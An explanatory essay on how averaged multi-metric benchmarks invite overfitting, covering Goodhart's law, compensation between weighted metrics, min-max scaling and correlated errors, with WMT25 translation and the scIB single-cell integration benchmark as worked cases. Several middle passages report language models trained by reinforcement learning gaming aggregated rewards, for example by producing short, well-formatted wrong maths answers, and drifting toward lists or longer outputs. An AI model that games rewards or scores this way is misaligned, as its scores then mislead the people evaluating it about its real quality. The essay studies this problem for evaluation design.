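# Optimising a method against an averaged multi-metric benchmark: how aggregate scores invite overfitting to the evaluation suite

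## Averaged benchmarks, Goodhart's law and the single-cell integration task

A benchmark is a shared test for computational methods, made up of a fixed collection of datasets or problems and a procedure that turns each method's output into numbers. Most tasks worth testing have several aspects (a translation should be accurate and read well), so most benchmarks compute several numbers per method, called component metrics. To rank the methods, the organisers combine these metrics into an aggregate score, usually a mean, which may give some metrics more weight than others.

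The WMT machine translation competition is a typical case. For the 2025 round, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, scored the entries on five metrics for most language pairs: grades from two language models acting as judges, and the outputs of three neural networks trained to imitate human ratings. They put the five on a common scale and took the unweighted average. Thirty-six teams had entered, and the organisers could not afford to have people read everything. They therefore used the average, with some priority for smaller open systems, to choose which entries went on to human judges (typically 18 per language pair). The remaining entries were ranked on the automatic score alone.

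Biologists have similar reasons for wanting one number. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 methods for merging measurements of individual cells from different laboratories. Including variants of each method, the study attempted 590 runs on 13 tasks and scored them with up to 14 metrics. An analyst cannot pick a method from a table with thousands of entries, but can pick one from a ranking. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues worried that without objective metrics, people would judge methods by their impressions of plots. They also wanted to help developers build better methods. But a developer who uses the benchmark this way starts working to raise the score, and economists had noticed decades earlier that this can make a measure less reliable.

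### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation through the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and set a target for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and called this Goodhart's law. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper as the first reference to the law. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes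 a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which was about audits of British universities.

Neither wording of Goodhart's law gives a mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They consider someone who has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so keeps the options whose M exceeds some threshold. On a benchmark, G is how well a method does its real job, M is the aggregate score, and the options are the competing methods.

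In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects large errors. For example, if quality and error both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, a method that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. The winner among fifty nearly equal methods therefore probably had some luck with the benchmark's datasets and will tend to score lower on new ones. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), describes this variant as the most benign and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the metric and the goal differ at all. The top scorer is still the best choice, but one should expect it to be less good than its score suggests.

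The extremal variant concerns scores so high that the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's post illustrates this with options scattered inside a circle, where those further right also tend to be higher up. The rightmost of a handful will usually be fairly high. But the circle's rightmost point is at middle height, and a search through enough options ends up near it, however strong the correlation was among ordinary ones. In translation, for example, fluency is a reasonable sign of quality only among systems that write in the right language. Kocmi and colleagues mention that a metric that estimates quality without a reference translation can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

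Causal failures arise when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a scoring model may learn to reward length because informative chatbot answers tend to be long. A developer who then optimises against that model gets longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves other people with their own aims. Benchmark organisers want good methods, but entrants also want a high rank and can tailor their methods to the metric once they know it. Some WMT25 participants had used one of the organisers' grading methods as a reward model, so training pushed their systems towards outputs that this method scored highly. Entrants can do this without acting in bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant connect the variant with Campbell's law, a similar law about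 social indicators that arguably predates Goodhart's.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection is fair, because an adversarial entrant always works through one of the other three mechanisms. The second is less convincing, because central banks had picked the measures of money with the steadiest records. A steady record is partly luck, so those measures would have become somewhat less steady afterwards through selection alone.

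For benchmarks, a more useful distinction may be between choosing a method and changing one. An analyst who picks from a list of finished methods does not alter their performance, so, as Garrabrant notes, causal failures cannot arise. Such failures can arise when a developer edits a method until its score goes up, so a published ranking that is a decent guide for the analyst can still be a poor target for the developer.

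The harm depends on the distribution of the error as well as its size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. When ξ follows a normal distribution, huge errors are vanishingly rare and only a very weak form of the law appears. When ξ follows a power law with thicker tails than the goal's own distribution, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so higher scores in that range go with worse results. A benchmark can therefore tolerate a little noise in every metric, but not a rare loophole worth more points than any honest improvement, because the methods that find it will fill the top of the ranking.

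### Overfitting to the data and overfitting to the metrics

The usual protection against an over-optimised score is a held-out dataset, one that the developers did not see while they were tuning. It protects against only half of the problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score of method m on dataset D is a sum:

S(m, D) = Q(m) + B(m) + E(m, D)

Q is the method's real quality, B is the credit that the metric wrongly gives or denies the method on any dataset, and E is whatever is specific to that method on that dataset. A developer who raises E has overfitted to the data, so the method scores well on the benchmark's own datasets but worse on others under the same metrics. A developer who raises B has overfitted to the metrics, and the high score will persist on new data without a matching gain in quality. Subtracting the score on a new dataset from the score on an old one cancels Q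 and B and leaves only the two E terms, so a held-out dataset can expose overfitting to the data but not to the metrics. Garrabrant's post makes the same point by describing test data as a second proxy that works because its error is independent of the first proxy's. When both scores use the same metric, they share the error B, so their errors are no longer independent.

Overfitting to the data is the familiar case, and held-out tasks can reveal it. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* (2026) examined programs that automatically rework the software around a language model so that the model completes more tasks. The experiment let each optimiser tune on a fixed set of tasks and then introduced new ones. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the original set, but these transferred weakly or became losses on the new tasks.

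Scores can also drop on new data because the new problems are harder. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, discuss two tests in which a language model repairs software. Leading models solved about 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified. Part of that gap reflects difficulty, because the makers of the newer test chose longer and harder tasks. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, it found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which inflates E. It also found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, including checks that rejected correct solutions. Those flaws belong in B, and new problems with equally faulty checks would not have revealed them.

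WMT25 is a clearer example of overfitting that a held-out dataset does not detect. Its test set was blind, so entrants could not fit their systems to the answers. But Kocmi and colleagues warn that developers had optimised some systems for the metrics in the average, which can inflate scores. In one common technique, the system generates many candidate translations, scores each with a quality metric and submits the highest-scoring one. This works on any text, so another blind test set would show the same inflation.

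In the published scores for English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first on the aggregate score, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. The smaller system scored higher on all three trained metrics (0.658 against 0.552 on one of them, CometKiwi), but Gemini scored higher with both language-model judges, by 84.5 to 75.0 and by 79.5 to 76.3. This pattern could result from tuning towards the trained metrics, a real advantage that the judges' scores didn't reflect, or a bias in the judges. Scoring more text with the same five metrics could not distinguish between these explanations, but having people read the translations could. WMT's official ranking uses human evaluation for the systems it covers, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes how professional annotators mark the errors.

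Averaging several metrics helps only as far as their errors differ, because an error they all share remains in the average. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied translation systems whose developers had used the same or related metrics for tuning and evaluation. The scores became less correlated with human judgments, and the distortion extended to metrics that nobody had optimised directly. Kocmi and colleagues used several kinds of metric partly to limit this problem, but acknowledge that the learned ones often correlate highly with each other.

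### Single-cell data and the integration task

Readers can tell a good translation from a bad one, but the single-cell integration task that Luecken and colleagues studied has no equivalent judges.

An active gene produces RNA, and a sequencing machine can count the RNA copies. Older "bulk" sequencing gives one average for many cells. McLean, Reynolds and Pratt (2024) explain in *Leveraging Multi-Tissue, Single-Cell Atlases as Tools to Elucidate Shared Mechanisms* that this average cannot show whether a gene has become more active in one type of cell or a type of cell has become more common. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA in each cell separately, producing a large table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count in every box.

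Each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one per gene, which is awkward to work in. Analysts compress the table into an embedding, which represents each cell by far fewer numbers and is meant to place similar cells close together. They look for clusters and give them cell-type labels such as "B cell" or "neutrophil", often by checking for marker genes, whose activity is characteristic of one type. McLean and colleagues note that labelling by hand is slow and hard to reproduce. The labels are expert opinion, and a second expert might label some cells differently.

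No single laboratory can map all human cells, so projects such as the Human Cell Atlas, an international consortium founded in 2016, combine data tables from many laboratories. A batch is a group of cells that one team handled and measured together. Reagents, laboratory protocols, sequencing depth and sampling time all vary between batches, and each can shift the counts. These shifts, called batch effects, may separate cells of the same kind in an uncorrected embedding merely because different laboratories processed them. Integration methods try to remove batch effects while keeping biological differences, and they output a corrected table, a joint embedding or a graph that links similar cells.

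The counts alone are not enough to tell whether a difference is technical or biological. If one hospital sequenced all the healthy donors and another all the patients, a gene's higher activity in the second batch might come from the disease or from the second hospital's equipment. A method that forces the two batches to overlap will erase both effects. Luecken and colleagues found a real example of this problem in lung data from two locations, the airway and the parenchyma, the tissue where gas exchange takes place. Endothelial cells function differently in the two locations, but the integration methods Seurat v3 and BBKNN merged them into one population, while Scanorama kept them separate.

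Grouping all the endothelial cells together, as Seurat and BBKNN do, may suit someone who wants a broad overview of cell types, so it is not necessarily a mistake. Luecken and colleagues recommend those two methods for that purpose when batch effects are strong. They also say that location, species or tissue can be treated as either batch or biology. For their benchmark, they had to decide which it would be in each task.

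This is why the benchmark has no ground truth, or known correct answer, to compare an output with. Nobody has seen what the combined data would look like without batch effects. Simulated data partly solve this problem, since whoever writes the simulation knows what went into it. But the simulations in this study contained less subtle biological variation than real tissue, and the study excluded them when ranking methods for the problems that analysts typically face. For real data, it relied largely on cell-type labels, assigned separately within each batch before integration. A label-based metric can check whether cells of one type stay together, but it can't detect the loss of any difference that the labels omit, such as the location of those endothelial cells.

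So the benchmark measures quality indirectly, with two groups of metrics. Batch-removal metrics measure how well cells from different batches mix. Bio-conservation metrics measure how much biological variation survives, partly using the labels and partly using patterns that do not depend on them, such as the stages of cell division. Both groups are needed, because a method that put every cell at the same point would mix the batches perfectly but erase all the biological variation, while one that did nothing would preserve that variation along with every batch effect. The aggregate score is a weighted mean of the two groups, so whoever sets the weights decides how much gain in one group makes up for a loss in the other.

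Luecken and colleagues saw the variety of metrics as a safeguard. They pointed out that, although BBKNN's own optimisation resembles one of the batch-removal metrics, no method ranked highly only by optimising a single metric. This is good evidence about the methods they tested, which were written before the study appeared, but weaker evidence about later ones. They hoped that later developers would build on their test tasks and metrics, and those developers could watch the aggregate score while they worked.

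## How a mean of metrics rewards trade-offs

A developer who tunes a method against an aggregate score sees one number rise or fall after each change. If the benchmark has n component metrics m₁, …, mₙ with positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, that number is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

A change that moves each metric by some amount Δmᵢ moves the score by the weighted sum of those amounts, so it pays whenever

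w₁Δm₁ + w₂Δm₂ + … + wₙΔmₙ > 0

Some of these terms can be negative, even heavily so, as long as the others outweigh them.

### Compensation and exchange rates

In an invented example, a method scores 0.70 on each of four equally weighted metrics, so its mean is 0.70. A revised version scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.20, which average 0.725, so it ranks higher. If the fourth metric measures how well integration preserves rare cell types, an analyst who studies rare cells would be much better off with the old version.

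Statisticians who rank countries on averaged indicators have the same problem. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, call it compensability: a large enough advantage on one variable can offset a disadvantage on another. In a weighted sum, variable r must rise by wⱼ/wᵣ to make up for the loss of one unit of variable j, whatever the level of performance. Losing the last unit of some quality therefore takes no more to offset than losing one unit of a surplus. In a sustainability index computed as a weighted sum, enough economic growth can make up for any amount of environmental destruction.

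A weight in a mean is therefore an exchange rate. People usually treat weights as measures of importance and give the largest weight to whatever they care about most. Munda and Nardo argue that this is a mistake, because an exchange rate depends on the units and importance does not. Suppose a loss of one percentage point of protected species is offset by 100 million euros of GDP. If the index switches to GDP per person, the same loss might be offset by 100 euros, so the weights have to change even though nobody's priorities have.

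Munda and Nardo say the consistent way to set the weights is to describe two cases that differ on two variables, adjust one value until the judges are indifferent between the cases, and repeat this until the answers determine every weight. A benchmark with 13 metrics would need 12 such judgements. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than rating importance, which is probably why few people do it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) at least tells index builders to discuss whether they want to allow compensation at all.

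Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that compensation between metrics can do real damage during optimisation. They trained language models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. The reward was the sum of three scores between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had moved towards short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

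The damage also appeared on test problems. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, this training raised the mean of the three criteria from 45.97 to 75.35 out of 100 but lowered its accuracy from 55.92 to 37.53.

Yuan and colleagues stress that this can happen even when none of the three criteria is faulty. The problem is that equal weights give a wrong answer in the right format and length twice the reward of a correct answer that fails on both. Their proposed remedy shifts weight during training towards whichever criteria are lagging, and it produced a model with an accuracy of 60.72 and a three-criterion mean of 66.75. A leaderboard that ranked the two trained models by that mean would put the much less accurate one almost nine points ahead.

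Equal weights did not always cause harm. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started with an accuracy of only 8.49, and the same training raised its accuracy to 15.87 and also raised its scores on the other two criteria. A mean permits bad trade-offs, but whether an optimiser makes them depends on which ones are available and how much effort they take.

### The cheapest metric moves first

Suppose that raising metric i by one unit takes cᵢ units of effort, such as days of work or training steps. If the metric has weight wᵢ in the mean, each unit of effort adds wᵢ/cᵢ to the score, so a developer who wants the score to rise fastest will work on the metric with the highest ratio.

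For example, let X and Y be two equally weighted metrics, and suppose an improvement of 0.01 takes one day on X and ten days on Y (again, invented numbers). Ten days of work on X add 0.05 to the score, and ten days on Y add 0.005. If the organisers think Y matters more and change the weights to 0.25 for X and 0.75 for Y, ten days on X still add 0.025, against 0.0075 for Y. Working on Y raises the score faster only when the weight of X drops below 1/11.

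This preference does harm when the changes that raise X also lower Y. The score still goes up as long as the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss, even if the benchmark exists to measure Y. If gains on X left Y unchanged, the preference would only waste time, because X would eventually reach its ceiling and the developer would turn to Y.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *GDPO* when they trained models with one reward for correct maths answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right. Their smallest model reached the maximum score for length within roughly the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

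They then tried to correct a larger model's priorities by changing the weights. With the weight on correctness kept at 1, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers to AIME competition problems that ran over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight on length was 0.25. As in the example above, a moderate change of weights cannot make up for a large difference in how hard the goals are to meet.

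Yuan and colleagues had a similar result when they gave accuracy twice the weight of format and of length. Accuracy after training was 45.92, which is better than 37.53 but still ten points below the untrained model. Their weights were 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so a wrong answer with the right format and length received the same reward as a correct answer with neither. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers, a kind of threshold that a plain weighted sum cannot express.

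An entrant also doesn't need to improve everywhere. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's test datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. When scores are averaged, the best strategy is to start with the datasets where the model could gain most and add more in that order until the gains cover the gap to the leader. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the median model of 22 would need to train on only 16 subjects.

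That figure is low for real cheating, since the calculation assumes that training on a subject produces a perfect score there and doesn't lower scores on other subjects. It also concerns datasets, which are harder to trade against each other than metrics computed on the same output. But the scores are added up the same way in both cases, so a large gain on a minority of components can decide the ranking.

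### Min-max scaling and the other entrants

Component metrics often have different ranges, so organisers rescale them before averaging. A common choice is min-max scaling, which gives the worst method in the pool 0 on each metric and the best method 1:

scaled score = (m − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

One raw unit of metric i then changes the aggregate score by wᵢ divided by the range of that metric across the pool. The less the methods differ on a metric, the larger its effective weight, an effect the published weights don't show.

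The following invented example has two equally weighted metrics. The pool initially contains only methods A, B and C, and then a weak method D is added.

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Raw mean | Scaled mean without D | Scaled mean with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.710 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.976 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.680 | 0.250 | 0.488 |
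| D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | – | 0.000 |

B has the higher raw mean because it trails A by only 0.02 on metric 1 and leads by 0.30 on metric 2. But 0.02 is the whole range of metric 1 among the first three methods, so scaling turns that gap into a full point, and A wins by 0.571 to 0.500. A gain of 0.01 on metric 1 then counts as much as a gain of 0.175 on metric 2. Adding D, which scores 0.50 on metric 1, widens that metric's range from 0.02 to 0.42, and the same 0.01 counts only as much as about 0.008 on metric 2. B now beats A by 0.976 to 0.571, although their raw scores have not changed.

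The developer of B could therefore have won by submitting D as a second entry. The ranking can also change without anyone intending it, because any benchmark that rescales scores to its current entrants may reorder the existing methods when someone adds or removes a poor one. The OECD warns that outliers can become "unintended benchmarks" during normalisation, and D is such an outlier.

A narrow range also magnifies noise. Among the first three methods, a change of 0.005 in C's score on metric 1 would shift its scaled mean by 0.125, more than the gap between A and B.

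Even when a benchmark averages ranks instead of scores, the order of two methods can depend on which others are in the pool. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on MMLU by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, and found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. Organisers can avoid the problem by fixing the two ends of each metric's scale in advance, but the ends they pick then determine how much of a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another.

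### Errors that survive averaging

The discussion so far assumes that each metric correctly measures its intended quality, but real metrics have errors. Averaging is supposed to reduce these errors, though how much it does depends on whether the metrics share them.

Suppose n metrics all try to measure the same quality, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is zero or positive. One can picture each error as the sum of two independent parts: a common part with variance ρσ², identical in all the metrics, and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², different in each. The separate parts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is only (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The common part has nothing to cancel against. The error of the mean therefore has the variance

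ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

With σ = 0.1 and n = 13, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.028 if the errors are independent and 0.073 if ρ = 0.5. In the second case, adding more metrics would hardly reduce the standard deviation, which would still be 0.071 with infinitely many.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same result as an effective number of metrics, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 13 metrics with a correlation ρ of 0.5, this is about 1.9, so averaging them removes no more error than averaging two independent metrics would. For a panel of four real scoring models, they measured an effective number of about 1.5.

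The same division applies to flaws that an optimiser exploits. A trick that wrongly adds 0.13 to one of 13 equally weighted metrics raises the aggregate score by 0.01, but one that adds 0.13 to all of them raises it by 0.13. In the integration benchmark, metrics that use the same cell-type labels share any errors or omissions in those labels, so averaging the metrics doesn't dilute these flaws.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for reward models, networks trained to predict which of several outputs people would prefer. It proves that a language model optimised against the average of many reward models approaches the ideal result if their errors have no common bias. If the errors do share a bias, the language model still converges, but on behaviour that suits the biased average.

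In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built groups of five reward models that differed only in the random seeds of their training, and optimised language models against each group's average score. A chat assistant trained this way wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A summariser doubled the length of its summaries. All five reward models in each group had learned to give higher scores to these features, so the average rewarded them too.

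Near-duplicate metrics cause a second problem by counting one quality twice. In an invented example, method P scores 0.80 on metric 1 and 0.60 on metric 2, while method Q scores 0.60 and 0.75. P wins by 0.700 to 0.675. If the organisers add a near-copy of metric 2, on which both methods score the same as before, Q wins by 0.700 to 0.667. Each metric still has equal weight, but the quality behind metric 2 now has two thirds of the total. Optimising for that quality also raises two scores at once.

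Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how duplicate benchmarks affect an overall ranking of 354 language model configurations. They repeated some of the 148 benchmarks in their collection, with identical scores, and recalculated the ranking. When all benchmarks had equal weight, the configurations moved by 1.95 places on average. When benchmarks with similar descriptions shared weight, the average movement fell to 0.63 places. The ranking comes from a fitted statistical model, so the size of the effect may differ for a simple mean.

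A metric closely related to another may still add information, because it is a new measurement with its own error. Lin and Lin therefore keep all the benchmarks but give less weight to those in areas that many benchmarks cover. This made their rankings more stable, but it predicted results on held-out benchmarks no better than equal weights did.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) develops weights of this kind for benchmark tasks. To use them, someone must first define a distance between tasks, and deciding how similar two metrics are may be as hard as deciding how important they are.

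### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers usually test more than one version of a method. Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good versions, and the error in each version's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, even though the method has not improved. The expected excess is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 versions and 3.2 for 1,000, so it grows more slowly as the number of versions increases.

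Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit of √(2 ln K) standard deviations for the best of K candidates, or about 3.0 for K = 100. The limit holds for any errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Only errors that differ between candidates count, because a metric that overrates all 100 versions by the same amount doesn't affect the choice among them.

The amount by which selection inflates the score depends on the standard deviation of the averaged error, which the variance formula gives. With 13 independent metrics and σ = 0.1 as before, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions will score about 0.07 above its true value. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess is 0.18. If the true value is 0.70, the developer will report about 0.77 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

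Usually some versions are better than others, so selection also yields real improvements. The table includes this effect by letting the true quality of the 100 versions vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 (also an invented figure). A developer who could see true quality would gain 0.125 over the average version by picking the best.

| Metrics in the mean | Standard deviation of the error | Overstatement, equal versions | Real gain, varying versions | Overstatement, varying versions |
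|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.22 |
| 13, correlation 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.18 | 0.071 | 0.15 |
| 13, independent | 0.028 | 0.07 | 0.110 | 0.03 |

Selecting on the score helps in every row. With independent errors, the developer gets most of the available improvement and can nearly trust the score. With correlated errors, the winner beats the average version by about 0.22 on the benchmark, but only 0.07 of that is real improvement.

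Testing on new data will reveal this inflation only if the errors come from the benchmark's datasets. Errors that the metrics share often come from the metrics themselves, because metrics that use the same labels or the same embedding overrate the same features on any dataset.

These calculations assume that the developer makes all 100 versions before scoring any. Developers normally look at each score before deciding what to try next, and this adaptive reuse of a test set can lead them towards the errors faster than random trials would.

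### When several metrics are harder to exploit than one

One defence of averaged benchmarks is that a single metric would be worse. The table supports this, since the mean of 13 metrics beats one metric even when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Experiments also support the defence. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat ordinary ones in 85.3% of comparisons, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models helped more when the models differed more. The win rate rose to 87.3% with five models that shared their initial training, and to 90% with five that shared only their training recipe and data sources.

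Afrin and Shihab found a smaller benefit when scoring models had to pick one of 32 answers to school maths problems. Averaging the scores of five models, instead of using one, led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often and clearly reduced the inflation of the winning score. However, the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so any panel had few correct answers to choose from.

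Whether a developer gains from deliberately exploiting one metric depends on whether the metrics conflict. On a benchmark with a single metric, every trick that raises the metric raises the score. Suppose instead that the benchmark averages 13 equally weighted metrics and a trick adds 0.26 to one of them. If the other twelve don't change, the aggregate score still rises by 0.02, so the extra metrics reduce the gain without removing it. If the trick also lowers each of the others by 0.03, the aggregate score falls by about 0.008 and the developer will drop the trick.

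Because the two groups of integration metrics conflict, averaging them rules out the most extreme solutions but still rewards many lopsided ones. A method that puts every cell at the same point might score 1 for batch removal and 0 for bio-conservation. With equal weights it averages 0.50 and loses to a method that scores 0.70 on both. But a method that scores 1.00 on one and 0.50 on the other averages 0.75 and beats the balanced method.

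Averaging works best when the metrics measure the same quality but have different flaws. Their errors partly cancel, and a trick that inflates one score is likely to leave the others unchanged or lower them. When the metrics measure different qualities, the mean trades these off at fixed rates, and having independent errors doesn't make those rates sensible. Integration benchmarks do both kinds of averaging. For instance, they average several measures of batch mixing, and they also average batch mixing with preservation of biological variation.

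Metrics can rise together without a real improvement. Yuan and colleagues also trained models on three highly correlated rewards, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Equal weights raised all three by a wide margin, from about 55 to 78 for helpfulness and by similar amounts for the others, with no sign that gains on one were offsetting losses on another. But the same reward model produced all three scores and did the final scoring on new prompts, so either a real improvement or a flaw common to the three scores would have produced this result.

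Analysing the scores cannot reveal an error that all the metrics share. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. For any set of scores, suppose that the true quality of some outputs is lower than one thought and that every metric overrates those outputs by exactly the difference. The scores and the disagreements between metrics stay the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires a measurement from outside the suite whose own errors have a different source, such as an exact check of the answer or, for integrated cells, a biological difference that none of the metrics' labels record.

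## The scIB and Open Problems scores: how weights and scaling change the winner

The benchmark by Luecken and colleagues is called scIB, short for single-cell integration benchmarking. Its formula is simple enough that readers can work out what each metric contributes. Other groups have since combined nearly the same metrics in different ways and got different winners.

### The scIB tasks and metrics

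The study ran 16 methods with different preprocessing, varying whether a method received every gene or only the 2,000 most variable ones, and whether each gene was rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Some methods also produce several kinds of output, which Luecken and colleagues scored separately. This made 68 combinations of method and preprocessing. The 13 tasks contained more than 1.2 million cells from 23 publications. Five tasks used RNA data, six used measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell, and two were simulations.

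Most of the 14 metrics rely either on distances between cells in an embedding or on a graph of each cell's nearest neighbours.

| Metric | Group | What a high score means | Uses cell-type labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| kBET | Batch removal | Among cells of one type, each neighbourhood has the same mix of batches as the whole. | Yes |
| Graph connectivity | Batch removal | Cells of one type form a single connected piece of the graph. | Yes |
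| Batch silhouette | Batch removal | Within a type, cells lie no closer to their own batch than to another. | Yes |
| iLISI | Batch removal | A cell's neighbours come from many batches. | No |
| Principal component regression | Batch removal | Knowing a cell's batch explains little of the variation in the data. | No |
| NMI | Bio-conservation | Clusters carry the same information as the labels. | Yes |
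| ARI | Bio-conservation | Clusters and labels agree on which pairs of cells belong together. | Yes |
| Cell-type silhouette | Bio-conservation | Cells lie closer to their own type than to the nearest other type. | Yes |
| cLISI | Bio-conservation | A cell's neighbours are mostly of one type. | Yes |
| Isolated label F1 | Bio-conservation | A cluster captures all the cells of a type found in few batches, and no others. | Yes |
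| Isolated label silhouette | Bio-conservation | Cells of such a type lie apart from the rest. | Yes |
| Cell-cycle conservation | Bio-conservation | The stages of cell division explain as much variation as before integration. | No |
| HVG conservation | Bio-conservation | The highly variable genes in each batch are the same as before. | No |
| Trajectory conservation | Bio-conservation | Cells on a path of development keep their order. | No |

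### What one metric weighs

Within each task, Luecken and colleagues min-max scaled every metric across all the runs, averaged the scaled metrics within each group, and combined the two averages:

S = 0.6 × bio-conservation + 0.4 × batch removal

Bio-conservation has a weight of 0.6 and batch removal 0.4, so offsetting a loss of 0.01 in bio-conservation takes a gain of 0.015 in batch removal. But each batch-removal metric has more weight than each bio-conservation metric, because five metrics share the 0.4 and get 0.08 each, while nine share the 0.6 and get about 0.067 each. A developer who can raise any one scaled metric by 0.1 with the same effort would therefore raise the overall score slightly more by choosing a batch-removal metric.

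The nine metrics that use cell-type labels have a combined weight of 0.64. An error in the labels can therefore affect almost two thirds of the score.

These weights hold only when all 14 metrics are available. HVG conservation needs a corrected gene table, so it doesn't apply to a method that returns only an embedding. For methods that return only a graph, Luecken and colleagues could compute three metrics in each group. The remaining metrics then share the weight of the missing ones:

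| Output | Bio-conservation metrics | Weight of each | Batch-removal metrics | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected gene table | 9 | 0.067 | 5 | 0.080 |
| Embedding | 8 | 0.075 | 5 | 0.080 |
| Graph | 3 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.133 |

Leaving a metric out has the same effect as filling the gap with the average of the method's other metrics in that group. This raises the score of a method that would have done badly on the missing metric. It also means that methods in the same ranking are scored by different formulas. For example, the iLISI metric resembles what BBKNN optimises. Because BBKNN returns a graph, iLISI has a weight of 0.133 in its score, compared with 0.08 in the score of a method that returns an embedding.

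Changing the set of metrics can reverse a result. McCarter (2026), in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, introduced the method ConDo and scored it with the 60/40 formula on six datasets from Open Problems, a later benchmark. On GTEx, a dataset of about 209,000 cells from several human tissues, ConDo lost to the older method ComBat by 0.646 to 0.705 on ten metrics but won by 0.695 to 0.640 on seven.

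The seven-metric version leaves out HVG conservation, cell-type silhouette and principal component regression, and ComBat tends to do well on the first and last of these. The two versions also compare different pools of methods, so part of the reversal may come from min-max scaling. McCarter dropped the three metrics on the grounds that embedding methods lack them. But *Batch Integration*, a page by Mueller, Luecken and Strobl on the Open Problems website, includes silhouette and regression scores for embedding methods such as scVI, so McCarter could have kept at least two of the three.

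### Why 60/40, and how much depends on it

Luecken and colleagues give reasons for most of their formula. They average within the groups first so that the number of available metrics doesn't change the balance between groups. They use min-max scaling so that every metric in a group has equal weight and equal power to separate the methods. They also cite a recommendation from machine learning to average scores before ranking, instead of averaging ranks. But in describing the score, they don't explain why they chose a 60/40 split or report results for other splits.

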